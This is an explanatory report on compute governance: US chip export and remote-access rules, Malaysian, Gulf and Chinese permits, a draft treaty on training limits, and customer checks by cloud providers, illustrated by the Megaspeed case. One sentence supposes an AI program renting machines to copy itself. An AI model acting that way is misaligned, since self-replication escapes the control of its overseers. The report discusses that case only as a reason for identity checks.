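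That cluster threshold was so high that hardly any company had a cluster that large in 2023. The order did not specify the precision of the operations, so the threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or about half that number at 8 bits. Both are at least 65 times the threshold in the remote access rule.

The order therefore placed a burden on very few companies, and it applied to American developers, whom export permits do not cover. But officials could not block anything that a company reported. The reporting duty was also easy to abolish because a president, not Congress, had created it. BIS proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The scheme ended too soon to show whether such reports would have helped anyone notice a dangerous project.

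### Malaysia: a permit for chips on their way out

Malaysia introduced its permit in July 2025, after allegations that smugglers were using the country as a route to China. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, American AI chips need a permit to leave the country but no licence to enter it. The permit therefore covers a server shipped to Shanghai but not one in Johor that a client in Shanghai uses remotely. Data centres do not have to disclose their users either, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market.

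Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, illustrates the legal gap. Megaspeed has been accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he could not see which law would justify an investigation if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres. Later that month, he said government agencies were checking the company.

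On 12 November 2026 Johari announced that a law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He also wants to know who operates each site and where it is. Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 were running. The Digital Ministry expects to introduce its data centre bill in Parliament in 2027.

The plan has several weaknesses. Data centres will have to declare only chips that are under US export controls. Tan points out that most data centres have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Electricity records could expose a site that has imported thousands of chips but draws almost no power. But The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports an argument from Tom's Hardware that these records could not give a reliable count. Johari has not said whether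 operators must disclose serial numbers or whether officials will inspect sites. Without serial numbers, an inspector who finds 1,000 chips cannot tell whether they are the same 1,000 that the operator declared.

Malaysia also lacks records that American companies have. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of buyers. The two governments need each other's help because BIS can obtain Nvidia's sales records but cannot send police into a building in Johor.

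Malaysia also has reasons to go slowly. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that, in the bank CIMB's worst case, the new American rules could lower the country's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. That case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and builders postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction.

### The Gulf: approval as part of a bargain

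In November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At 54,000 TPP per chip, that is about 1.9 billion TPP for each company, or more than 150 times the threshold in the remote access rule. The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them in its statement. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of making them public. Until then, outsiders cannot judge how strict the requirements are, and other countries cannot tell what they would have to offer for a similar approval.

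The UAE obtained better terms in July 2026, when BIS gave its government and certain companies the standing authorisation described earlier. The government's authorisation does not cover state-owned corporations or contractors, according to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). BIS can end the arrangement if G42 does not become an American company by April 2027, but until then the bureau no longer reviews each shipment. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reported at the time that Saudi Arabia had not received the same status.

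Diplomacy seems to have counted for at least as much as data centre security. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials lobbied for years, promised to invest 1.4 trillion dollars in the United States, and succeeded after their country joined the American war against Iran. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42. In January 2025 he and others agreed to pay 500 million dollars for 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, and the White House denies it. A standing authorisation for named companies is attractive to bargain for, and outsiders cannot easily tell what the buyer gave in return.

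### China: a second permit from the buyer's government

A Chinese company that wants Nvidia's H200 needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments. By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies had held off on buying after guidance from the Chinese government.

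In July, Chinese officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some Nvidia H200 chips. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that each buyer had to state how many chips it wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. The American clearances totalled about 750,000, so Beijing's limit was the one that constrained purchases.

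Beijing's aims are nearly the reverse of Washington's. It wants Chinese developers to have enough good chips to keep up, but not so many that they stop buying from Chinese chipmakers. In January, officials told companies to buy H200s only when "necessary", without defining the word, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). They also considered requiring each H200 buyer to purchase a set share of domestic chips. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the July decision as temporary relief for companies short of chips for training. Vague criteria let the government tighten or loosen its policy without publishing a new rule, but make it hard for companies to plan.

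The first chips arrived in August under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. This requirement protects Chinese chipmakers in their home market, but it also sends Chinese companies to foreign data centres, where the remote access rule took effect three months later. By 18 November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite the American approvals, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

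### Permits for every user

Most proposals to cover all users begin with a chip register, a record of who holds each chip. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international version in which makers and resellers would report every transfer. A register would show who is importing the chips, which was Johari's question, but not what anyone does with them, so some proposals add a licence for large training runs.

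MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would allow training runs below 10²² operations without supervision and ban runs above 10²⁴, with exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. For a run between the two limits, the government responsible would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The ban would begin at a hundredth of the size that Biden's executive order required developers to report. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

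The treaty would also place every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or its equivalent in other chips, in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. This threshold is 253,184 TPP, about a forty-seventh of the one in the remote access rule. Three eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it, and a single GB200 rack would exceed it ten times over. Chips on a fast enough network would count together, so owners could not avoid the threshold by spreading them across rooms. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them where necessary and register them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

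The figure of 16 comes mostly from how long a forbidden run would take. The authors assume 8-bit operations and chips that reach half their peak speed:

16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the lower limit in a week, but would need a hundred times as long, or two years, to reach the ban at 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions, a company with 757 H100s, just under the threshold in the remote access rule, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. Another aim was to leave hobbyists alone, and few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025.

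Finding clusters this small would be difficult. According to the paper, intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s. It leaves open whether they could find one with 1,000, and predicts that the search would become quite difficult below 100. For smaller clusters, governments would depend on sales records, interviews, inspections and informers. The paper bases the threshold on what the chips could do, and acknowledges that enforcing it would be a challenge.

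The threshold would also need to fall over time, because better algorithms have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could do with 16 H100s what takes 432 today, and keeping the same protection would mean monitoring anything larger than about 0.6 of an H100. To avoid having governments monitor home computers, the plan would restrict research into better algorithms. This restriction may be the most intrusive part of the plan.

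### Should domestic users need permission too?

The argument for covering domestic users is that a model that could help people make a biological weapon would be about as dangerous whether its developer was in Shanghai or Texas. Scher and colleagues apply this argument to every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also argue that governments regulate far smaller risks in the nuclear industry and so should not accept even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts.

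How far this justifies a permit depends on whether officials can tell which training runs are dangerous. The paper concedes that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, and concludes that the limit should be low. Someone less worried about superintelligence could object that a low limit would stop many harmless models for each dangerous one.

The most straightforward objection is the burden on chip owners and AI developers. A university department with three AI servers might have to move them to a monitored site, and no company could train a new general model as large as those already on the market. The authors accept that industry and financial markets would suffer, but they don't estimate how much. They reply that people could keep using existing models and that owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

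The plan would also involve a great deal of surveillance. Inspectors would look at training code and data, which might include trade secrets or medical records. To protect this information, the draft treaty provides for supervised access, logs of who saw what, and a ban on removing storage devices from the site. These safeguards do less to protect researchers, because the plan also calls for governments to track the people able to do restricted work.

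The objection about government power is harder to answer. A Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² operations would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. The paper acknowledges that governments could abuse such powers, but argues that the alternative is worse because, without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. It suggests limiting the abuse through narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency.

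That reply depends on its forecast. A reader who thinks superintelligence is distant, or that many companies would reach it together, has less reason to accept the new powers. The comparison also leaves out milder measures. A reporting duty like the one in Biden's order affects a handful of companies and gives no official a veto, so it also could not stop a dangerous training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their treaty and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures like the one the United States had until January 2025.

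## How would a compute provider check its customers?

A compute provider checks its customers by finding out who they are, who owns them and what they want the chips for, and then comparing their actual use with what they said. Most proposals for these know-your-customer (KYC) checks copy the procedure banks use. In 2023 Egan and Heim found that American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. BIS has since attached two narrower duties to exports of chips.

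### Four proposals and two rules

Egan and Heim wanted checks on customers using at least as much compute as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Only a handful of developers would have reached that threshold, and a company that can spend an estimated 50 million dollars on training can afford the administrative cost. They also suggested that large technology companies keep similar records of their own use, because customer checks would miss developers that use their own data centres instead of renting compute.

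Heim and colleagues proposed that providers secure the hardware, keep records, verify what customers report, and enforce the rules. As an enforcer, a provider could refuse chips to a developer until the developer proved that it had notified the government of a large training run.

The US Commerce Department made its own proposal in January 2024. The text, in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), sets no compute threshold for identity checks. American cloud companies would have had to check every foreign customer, even one who opened a free trial account to host a website, because the department was worried about foreign hackers renting American servers as well as about AI training. The checks would also have applied to the Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s in Virginia that the remote access rule does not cover, although the provider would normally have had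 to identify that company, not refuse it service. The proposal was still not final in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders it was based on.

California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed duties on anyone operating a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. The duties would have applied when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, which meant more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above 100 million dollars. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

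| Scheme | Whom the checks cover | When they begin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Large customers of US compute providers, domestic and foreign | As total use approaches that of a GPT-4 training run | Proposal |
| Heim and colleagues, 2024 | The same, with checks on large workloads too | When use reaches the scale of the most advanced models | Proposal |
| Commerce Department, January 2024 | Foreign customers of US cloud companies and of their foreign resellers | Before any account opens | Not final in March 2025 |
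| California's SB 1047, 2024 | All customers of very large clusters | When a customer uses enough compute for a covered model | Vetoed |
| BIS rule of January 2026 | Remote users of H200-class chips sold to China or Macau | When the seller applies for a licence | In force |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Customers of data centres outside the United States | Before a seller ships chips | In force |

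### Identity and ownership

A check starts with documents. Egan and Heim suggest collecting a company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, tax number and governing rules, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For the people who run or own it, the provider would need full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and official identity numbers. The provider would then compare these details with government registers. A genuine company should have most of them ready, because its bank has already asked for them.

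The Commerce Department's list had fewer items about company law and more about traces that a hacker might leave. It included the card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet the customer paid with, where the customer would use the service, and the IP address and time of each login. Egan and Heim give another reason for checking identity, specific to AI. A program that tried to rent machines to copy itself would have to pass as a legal entity.

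The name on the contract may belong to a front company, so the provider also needs to identify the beneficial owner. The Commerce proposal defined this as any individual who exercised substantial control over the customer, or who owned or controlled at least 25 per cent of it. Suppose a man in Shanghai owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which in turn owns 40 per cent of the customer. He counts because he controls the holding company and, through it, the whole 40 per cent, even though multiplying the two stakes gives only 24 per cent. If six unrelated investors each owned a sixth of the customer, all would fall below 25 per cent, and the provider would have to ask who runs the company.

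An American customer was exempt from the proposed checks only if all its beneficial owners were American too. A company registered in Delaware with a majority owner in Shanghai would therefore have been checked. SB 1047 did not require providers to identify beneficial owners, so it would have been weak against front companies, though the bill was intended more to address dangerous models than foreign buyers.

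Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the information that providers now collect. For large orders, they suggest that providers adopt the enhanced due diligence used by banks, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer's owners. This would be excessive for a student renting one chip, but few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so providers would rarely need to do it.

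### Screening and stated purpose

The provider then compares the names with official lists. Egan and Heim point to the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies and to BIS's Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Aliases and dates of birth help identify the right person, because many people share a name with someone on a list.

A company founded last month won't be on any list, so Egan and Heim want the government to describe "high-risk" customers and providers to report them. Possible signs include unclear funding, owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, logins from that country, large flows of data to or from it, and a request for far more compute than the best current models need. These signs vary in quality. Unexplained funding for an order worth tens of millions of dollars is a good reason to ask questions.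 A director's post at a Chinese university is weak evidence, and so is the apparent origin of a login, which a customer can change in minutes.

The provider also asks what the compute is for and whether the customer will rent it to others. It usually cannot verify the answers beforehand, but it can compare them with later use. If a customer said it was running a finished model and then orders a network built for training, the provider has reason to ask for an explanation.

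A customer's purpose already mattered before the remote access rule. In May 2025 BIS warned of penalties for giving access to advanced chips while knowing, or having reason to know, that companies from China and similar countries, or others acting for them, would use the chips to train models, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because the warning covers training done on such companies' behalf, a provider must also ask about its customer's clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that data centres, and in turn their customers, may have to rewrite their contracts to get that information.

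### The size of the order

Egan and Heim's scheme counts the total operations a customer runs, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours on the bill. Many contracts state the total at the outset. If a customer buys more as it goes along, the provider would keep a running total and start the full check before the customer reached the threshold. BIS instead counts the capacity a customer has available at one time, in TPP, so the provider has to look at every new allocation of chips, even a brief one.

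Any published threshold gives customers a reason to split their orders to stay below it. Once American banks had to report transactions above 10,000 dollars in a day, some clients began spreading deposits over several days and accounts. A developer could divide a project among subsidiaries or providers in the same way. A provider can look for accounts with the same owners, payment details or login addresses, and many already do, to stop people from evading their terms of service. But a provider cannot see what a customer rents elsewhere. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about customers who split their orders, and ask the government for guidance because American competition law may restrict what rivals tell each other.

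### What a provider can infer during use

A provider can monitor customers without reading their code or data. It learns a good deal from the order itself, because the customer has to specify the chips and the network between them. Servers training one model together must constantly exchange results, so they all need fast connections to each other. Servers running a finished model to answer users' questions can often be split into separate groups, each with a good internet connection.

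A customer's bill shows the most computing they could have done, and power draw helps the provider estimate how much less they actually did. Ninety H100 servers at 10.2 kilowatts each draw up to 918 kilowatts, so if the meter shows a small fraction of that for weeks, the customer is barely using them. Network traffic between servers helps show whether they are working on a single task. Some providers also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are, which improves the estimate but may expose details of the customer's work.

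A customer can disguise a training run by pausing it, adding pointless calculations or changing how the servers exchange data. This wastes hours that a customer renting several hundred chips must pay for, though a state-backed customer might well accept the expense.

Even if the test were still 95 per cent accurate in a commercial data centre, it would produce many false alarms, because reportable training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 2,000 large rentals a year, of which ten are reportable. The test would flag nine or ten of those, along with about 100 of the other 1,990, so roughly ten in every eleven alarms would be false. A provider could reasonably use such a test to decide which customers to question, but not to cut anyone off automatically.

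Heim and colleagues claim only that a provider can probably recognise large-scale inference and pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. Later stages can include reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. This is presumably harder to classify because it mixes the patterns of training and inference. Without seeing the code or data, a provider also cannot distinguish a chatbot from a model trained on virus genomes, or confirm that a developer ran the safety tests it promised.

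### Records, reports and refusals

Records let investigators trace a model or an attack back to a customer. The Commerce proposal would have required providers to keep identity documents, notes on how they verified them, and an explanation of any discrepancy for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. SB 1047 would have required seven years. BIS's regulations already require exporters to keep records for five years. Two years is short for tracing a model, since people may still be using it long after the developer has closed the account that trained it.

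The schemes differ in how much information the government would receive. Under Egan and Heim's plan, providers would report only customers who matched a high-risk profile and would keep the other files themselves. The Commerce proposal asked each provider for a yearly certificate describing its procedures and stating how many foreign customers it had failed to verify and when it would close each of their accounts. During verification, the provider could limit a customer's account or monitor it more closely.

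Resellers complicate customer checks because a provider that rents to a reseller has no direct contact with the final customer. The Commerce proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Under AGORA's text, the Commerce Secretary could also exempt a provider from the identity checks if it had a good enough programme for detecting abuse.

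If a customer fails a check after it already has access to chips, a provider can do more than a seller, because it can end a rental at any time, whereas a seller no longer controls chips that have gone to another country. The provider can also take smaller steps, such as reducing the number of chips or stopping one workload. Heim and colleagues call closing an account highly feasible, and many providers do it routinely. A provider cannot currently refuse to run one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

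### What the two 2026 rules ask for

Under BIS's January 2026 rule, a seller who wants case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China or Macau must send BIS a description of the recipient's customer checks. Those checks must keep out military and military-intelligence users, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List. The seller must also list the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

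If the recipient rents out the chips, the seller must also verify that the recipient will not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The seller must verify too that the recipient will not give barred parties remote access to anything trained on the chips. BIS says it will routinely confirm that relevant parts of these certifications are accurate.

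The list of users will go out of date quickly. A cloud company in Shanghai would have to name nearly all its intended customers for these chips before the chips arrived. The published condition does not mention updating the list when new customers sign up, although an individual licence could require it.

The remote access rule covers data centres elsewhere. Under Note 3 to § 744.24, the seller should obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. According to National Law Review, this makes the seller learn about its customer's customers. The checks must cover any ownership or control from Macau or an embargoed country, with no minimum percentage, because BIS wants to stop companies avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". So the seller has to ask about a Chinese minority shareholder, even though the licence requirement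 depends on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent.

BIS treats a data centre operator's failure to answer a seller's questions as a warning sign, or "red flag". This gives sellers a strong reason to insist on answers and operators a strong reason to prepare them. It is less effective against an operator that gives false answers, because the seller relies on checks made by the operator, who wants the chips.

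A weaker duty continues after delivery. Besides giving the notice about later changes of use, a seller who ships without a licence must tell the recipient to follow the Bureau of Industry and Security's general know-your-customer guidance, according to National Law Review. Under that guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, companies should first decide whether a transaction contains any red flags.

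### A worked example

Suppose a software company registered in Tokyo, with a parent company headquartered in Shenzhen, asks a Japanese data centre operator for 90 eight-chip H100 servers in Osaka and ten more in Nagoya. Japan is not a destination that requires a licence by itself, so whether one is needed depends on the users.

Osaka: 90 × 8 × 15,832 = 11,399,040 TPP

Nagoya: 10 × 8 × 15,832 = 1,266,560 TPP

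Together: 12,665,600 TPP

The Osaka order is under the threshold of 12 million, but the two orders together exceed it. If the sites count as linked, a server maker that knows the facts needs a licence even to ship only the ten servers for Nagoya. If the operator already has all 100 servers in place, the operator itself must get the licence before it gives the customer access.

Whether the sites are linked depends on how the operator runs them. The definition given earlier requires all three of shared resources, balanced workloads and replicated data, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses "or" instead of "and". On Katten's wording, Nagoya might count as linked even if it did nothing more than store backup copies of Osaka's data. A cautious operator would treat that as a link and record how it reached its total.

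| Question | How the data centre finds out | What the seller must obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Who ultimately owns or controls the customer? | Company registers and ownership documents, followed up to Shenzhen | The result, and an account of how the data centre checks ownership |
| Do Osaka and Nagoya work as one system? | Its own network design | Information on both sites, whichever one receives the shipment |
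| How much can other restricted-country companies use? | Billing records, matched with ownership checks | The total for all such customers |
| Is any other customer training or supplying models for such a company? | Questions and contract terms about customers' clients | Evidence that the data centre asks |
| What share of the computing capacity does the customer use? | Billing records | The share, because of the 2023 provision |
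| Will the use change later? | Monitoring of new orders and allocations | Nothing more at the time of sale, but it must give notice of the licence requirement |

Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists similar questions. The answers about other customers can change the result even if the sites are not linked. Suppose a second Chinese-owned company already rents five H100 servers in Osaka. The two customers together have 95 servers there, or 12,032,320 TPP. That is just over the threshold if BIS adds customers together, which is the open question discussed earlier.

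The customer's share matters because BIS reads its 2023 provision as covering a remote user with more than half of a data centre's compute. If Osaka has 150 such servers in all, the Tokyo company would use 60 per cent of them, and the shipment would need a licence even without the ten servers in Nagoya.

The customer could also rent the ten extra servers from an unconnected operator. Neither operator would then exceed the threshold, and as § 744.24 is worded, neither would need a licence under it. But it would be harder to train one model on all 100 servers.

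The same order would not have triggered a customer check under SB 1047, because 800 H100s would need about four years to reach the bill's threshold, even at their peak 16-bit speed. The Commerce Department's proposal would have required an identity check before the customer could rent a single server, but only if the operator in Osaka was an American company or was reselling an American company's service.

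## Do customer checks stop barred buyers?

A customer check can stop a barred buyer only if a rule bars the buyer and the check reveals who the buyer is. For rented chips, such a rule mostly did not exist until November 2026. Large Chinese companies could sign leases in their own names, and providers had no clear legal reason to refuse them, so those leases are poor evidence of how well checks work. Cases in which someone may have hidden the owner or user are a better test, but few are public. Much of the evidence therefore comes from finance, where banks and the firms that set up companies have made similar checks for decades.

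### What Chinese companies have rented abroad

The largest reported rental is by Tencent, owner of the messaging service WeChat. The Financial Times reported on 30 September 2026 that Tencent had leased about 100,000 advanced AI chips from the American cloud provider Oracle for five years. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026) adds that Tencent was to pay about 30 per cent in advance, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

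Neither company has named the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* looks for clues in the price:

7 billion dollars ÷ (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.60 dollars per chip-hour

In August, an H100 cost about $2.80 an hour on a one-year contract. A price this much lower fits a bulk order of H100s or H200s better than one of newer chips. If all the chips were H100s, Tencent would have access to about 1.58 billion TPP, 132 times the threshold in the remote access rule.

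Other Chinese developers have also rented chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describes several leases and negotiations, drawing partly on the Financial Times and CNBC. Some involve chips that Chinese companies are not allowed to buy, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

| Customer | Where | Reported size | How firm the report is |
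|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Oracle data centres in South-East Asia | About 100,000 chips, about 7 billion dollars | Unnamed sources; the companies have not commented |
| Tencent | Japan and Australia, from the Japanese operator Datasection | More than 1.2 billion dollars of Blackwell rentals | Financial Times report of December 2025 |
| Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models | A facility in Thailand | Blackwell chips, number unknown | Statement by the White House |
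| Moonshot | Europe | 8,000 or more Blackwell chips | One unnamed source; talks only |
| ByteDance and Alibaba | South-East Asia | Number unknown | Described as the region's biggest data centre clients |

The European talks concerned chips for inference. If the chips were B200s, 8,000 of them would have an aggregate TPP of 288 million, 24 times the threshold.

Most of these rentals appear to have been lawful when the companies agreed to them. The Financial Times described leases like Tencent's as legal under the rules of the time. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), renting was attractive partly because it seemed lawful, which reduced the incentive to smuggle chips into China. These leases are not failed checks, since Oracle could tell that Tencent is Chinese without studying ownership documents.

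It is not entirely clear whether these leases were legal. BIS warned in May 2025 about training models for Chinese companies, and it now interprets its 2023 provision as covering any shipment to a data centre where one such company uses more than half the compute. Whether Tencent's lease breached that provision depends on how many chips Tencent uses at each site, and neither company has disclosed the sites. Buying Blackwell chips would have been unlawful for Moonshot, but most companies then understood the rules to allow renting them in Thailand. BIS could still object to the original shipment if the exporter knew that the chips were mainly for Moonshot.

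The same leases will be a better test in 2027. Data centres need a licence by 17 February to keep serving large Chinese customers, and Oracle's American headquarters does not exempt it. The rule applies to new projects from the start. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a New York Times report about A201, a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 and supply a large Chinese technology company from hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers. A competent check should identify a customer that big, and the outcome will then depend on BIS's licensing decision.

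### Megaspeed and the missing shareholder

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users, comes closer to a real test of ownership checks. According to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed began as an offshore unit created in Singapore in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. In the year from June 2024, Megaspeed bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, enough to fill several large clusters.

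UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, from which Megaspeed could serve Chinese companies remotely. This arrangement was not necessarily illegal, but it could have been if Megaspeed was acting for a Chinese company.

An Nvidia spokesperson said the company had confirmed that Megaspeed was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders, and had found no evidence of diversion. If Nvidia was right about the headquarters and shareholders, the 2023 licence requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent did not apply to Megaspeed. When a Chinese parent sells or spins off a foreign subsidiary, the requirement no longer covers that subsidiary on the basis of its parent, even if the same people still run it. The remote access rule's checks on control are meant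 to close this gap.

Singapore's findings show why control of a company is harder to check than shareholding. Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that, according to the Singaporean government, the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang had been Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers. Police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. A share register would not have revealed that role, and a questionnaire would have revealed it only if the company had answered truthfully.

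The US investigation has taken longer. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the dates published by the Commerce and Justice departments in November 2026. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang that month. The Justice Department then took over the investigation.

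Much of what the press has reported about Megaspeed is still allegation. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* stresses that authorities have disclosed no charges against the company. Megaspeed says its business was legitimate and lawful.

| Question | Allegation or suspicion | What the authorities had established by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled Megaspeed? | Ties to 7Road and Chinese investors continued after the spin-off | Alice Huang was a key controller and understated her role |
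| Did Alice Huang make false declarations about server purchases? | Singapore's police suspected it | Insufficient evidence against her; inquiries into the company and six other people continue |
| Did chips go to China? | US officials saw chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian site in 2024 and suspected that someone would move them | Not established |
| Did Megaspeed break US export law? | Subject of a criminal investigation | No charges announced against the company or Alice Huang |
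| Was Alice Huang working for Chinese intelligence? | Several news organisations reported official suspicions | No conclusion |

Whatever the investigators conclude, the timing casts doubt on sellers' checks. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after the government asked for its records, which suggests that the inquiry prompted the decision, rather than a routine check. By then, Megaspeed had probably received most of the $2 billion worth of chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had also been slow, delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.

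Under the remote access rule, a seller would also have to ask Megaspeed who was renting its chips. This is better than asking about shareholders, because it concerns how the chips are used and an operator can answer from its billing records. However, the seller would have been getting this information from Megaspeed itself.

### Nvidia's limits on its own partners

Nvidia has introduced some restrictions that go beyond what the law required at the time. According to Tom's Hardware, a revision of its list of approved buyers more than halved the number in Asia. In early November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Sales staff gave the instruction verbally, and it applies worldwide but only to new contracts. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it. According to Eastland, Nvidia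 announced at the end of November that neoclouds (small specialist cloud companies) outside the United States would have to run software that can track the location of its chips.

Nvidia's reported quota limits the share of a provider's business that can go to Chinese companies, while BIS limits the amount of compute. If a provider keeps all its chips in one data centre and has 1,000 H100s, the quota would let it rent up to 490 to Chinese companies, or 7.8 million TPP, which is below BIS's threshold. With 20,000 H100s, it could rent out 9,800, or 155 million TPP, nearly thirteen times the threshold. The two limits coincide at about 1,547 H100s, so Nvidia's quota is stricter only for providers with fewer chips than that.

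Nvidia may have had another part of the law in mind, the 2023 provision under which BIS tests whether a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre. No Chinese company can do so if other customers use at least 51 per cent of it. But the reported quota covers a partner's whole business, so a partner with three sites of equal size could rent one of them entirely to a Chinese company and still meet the quota.

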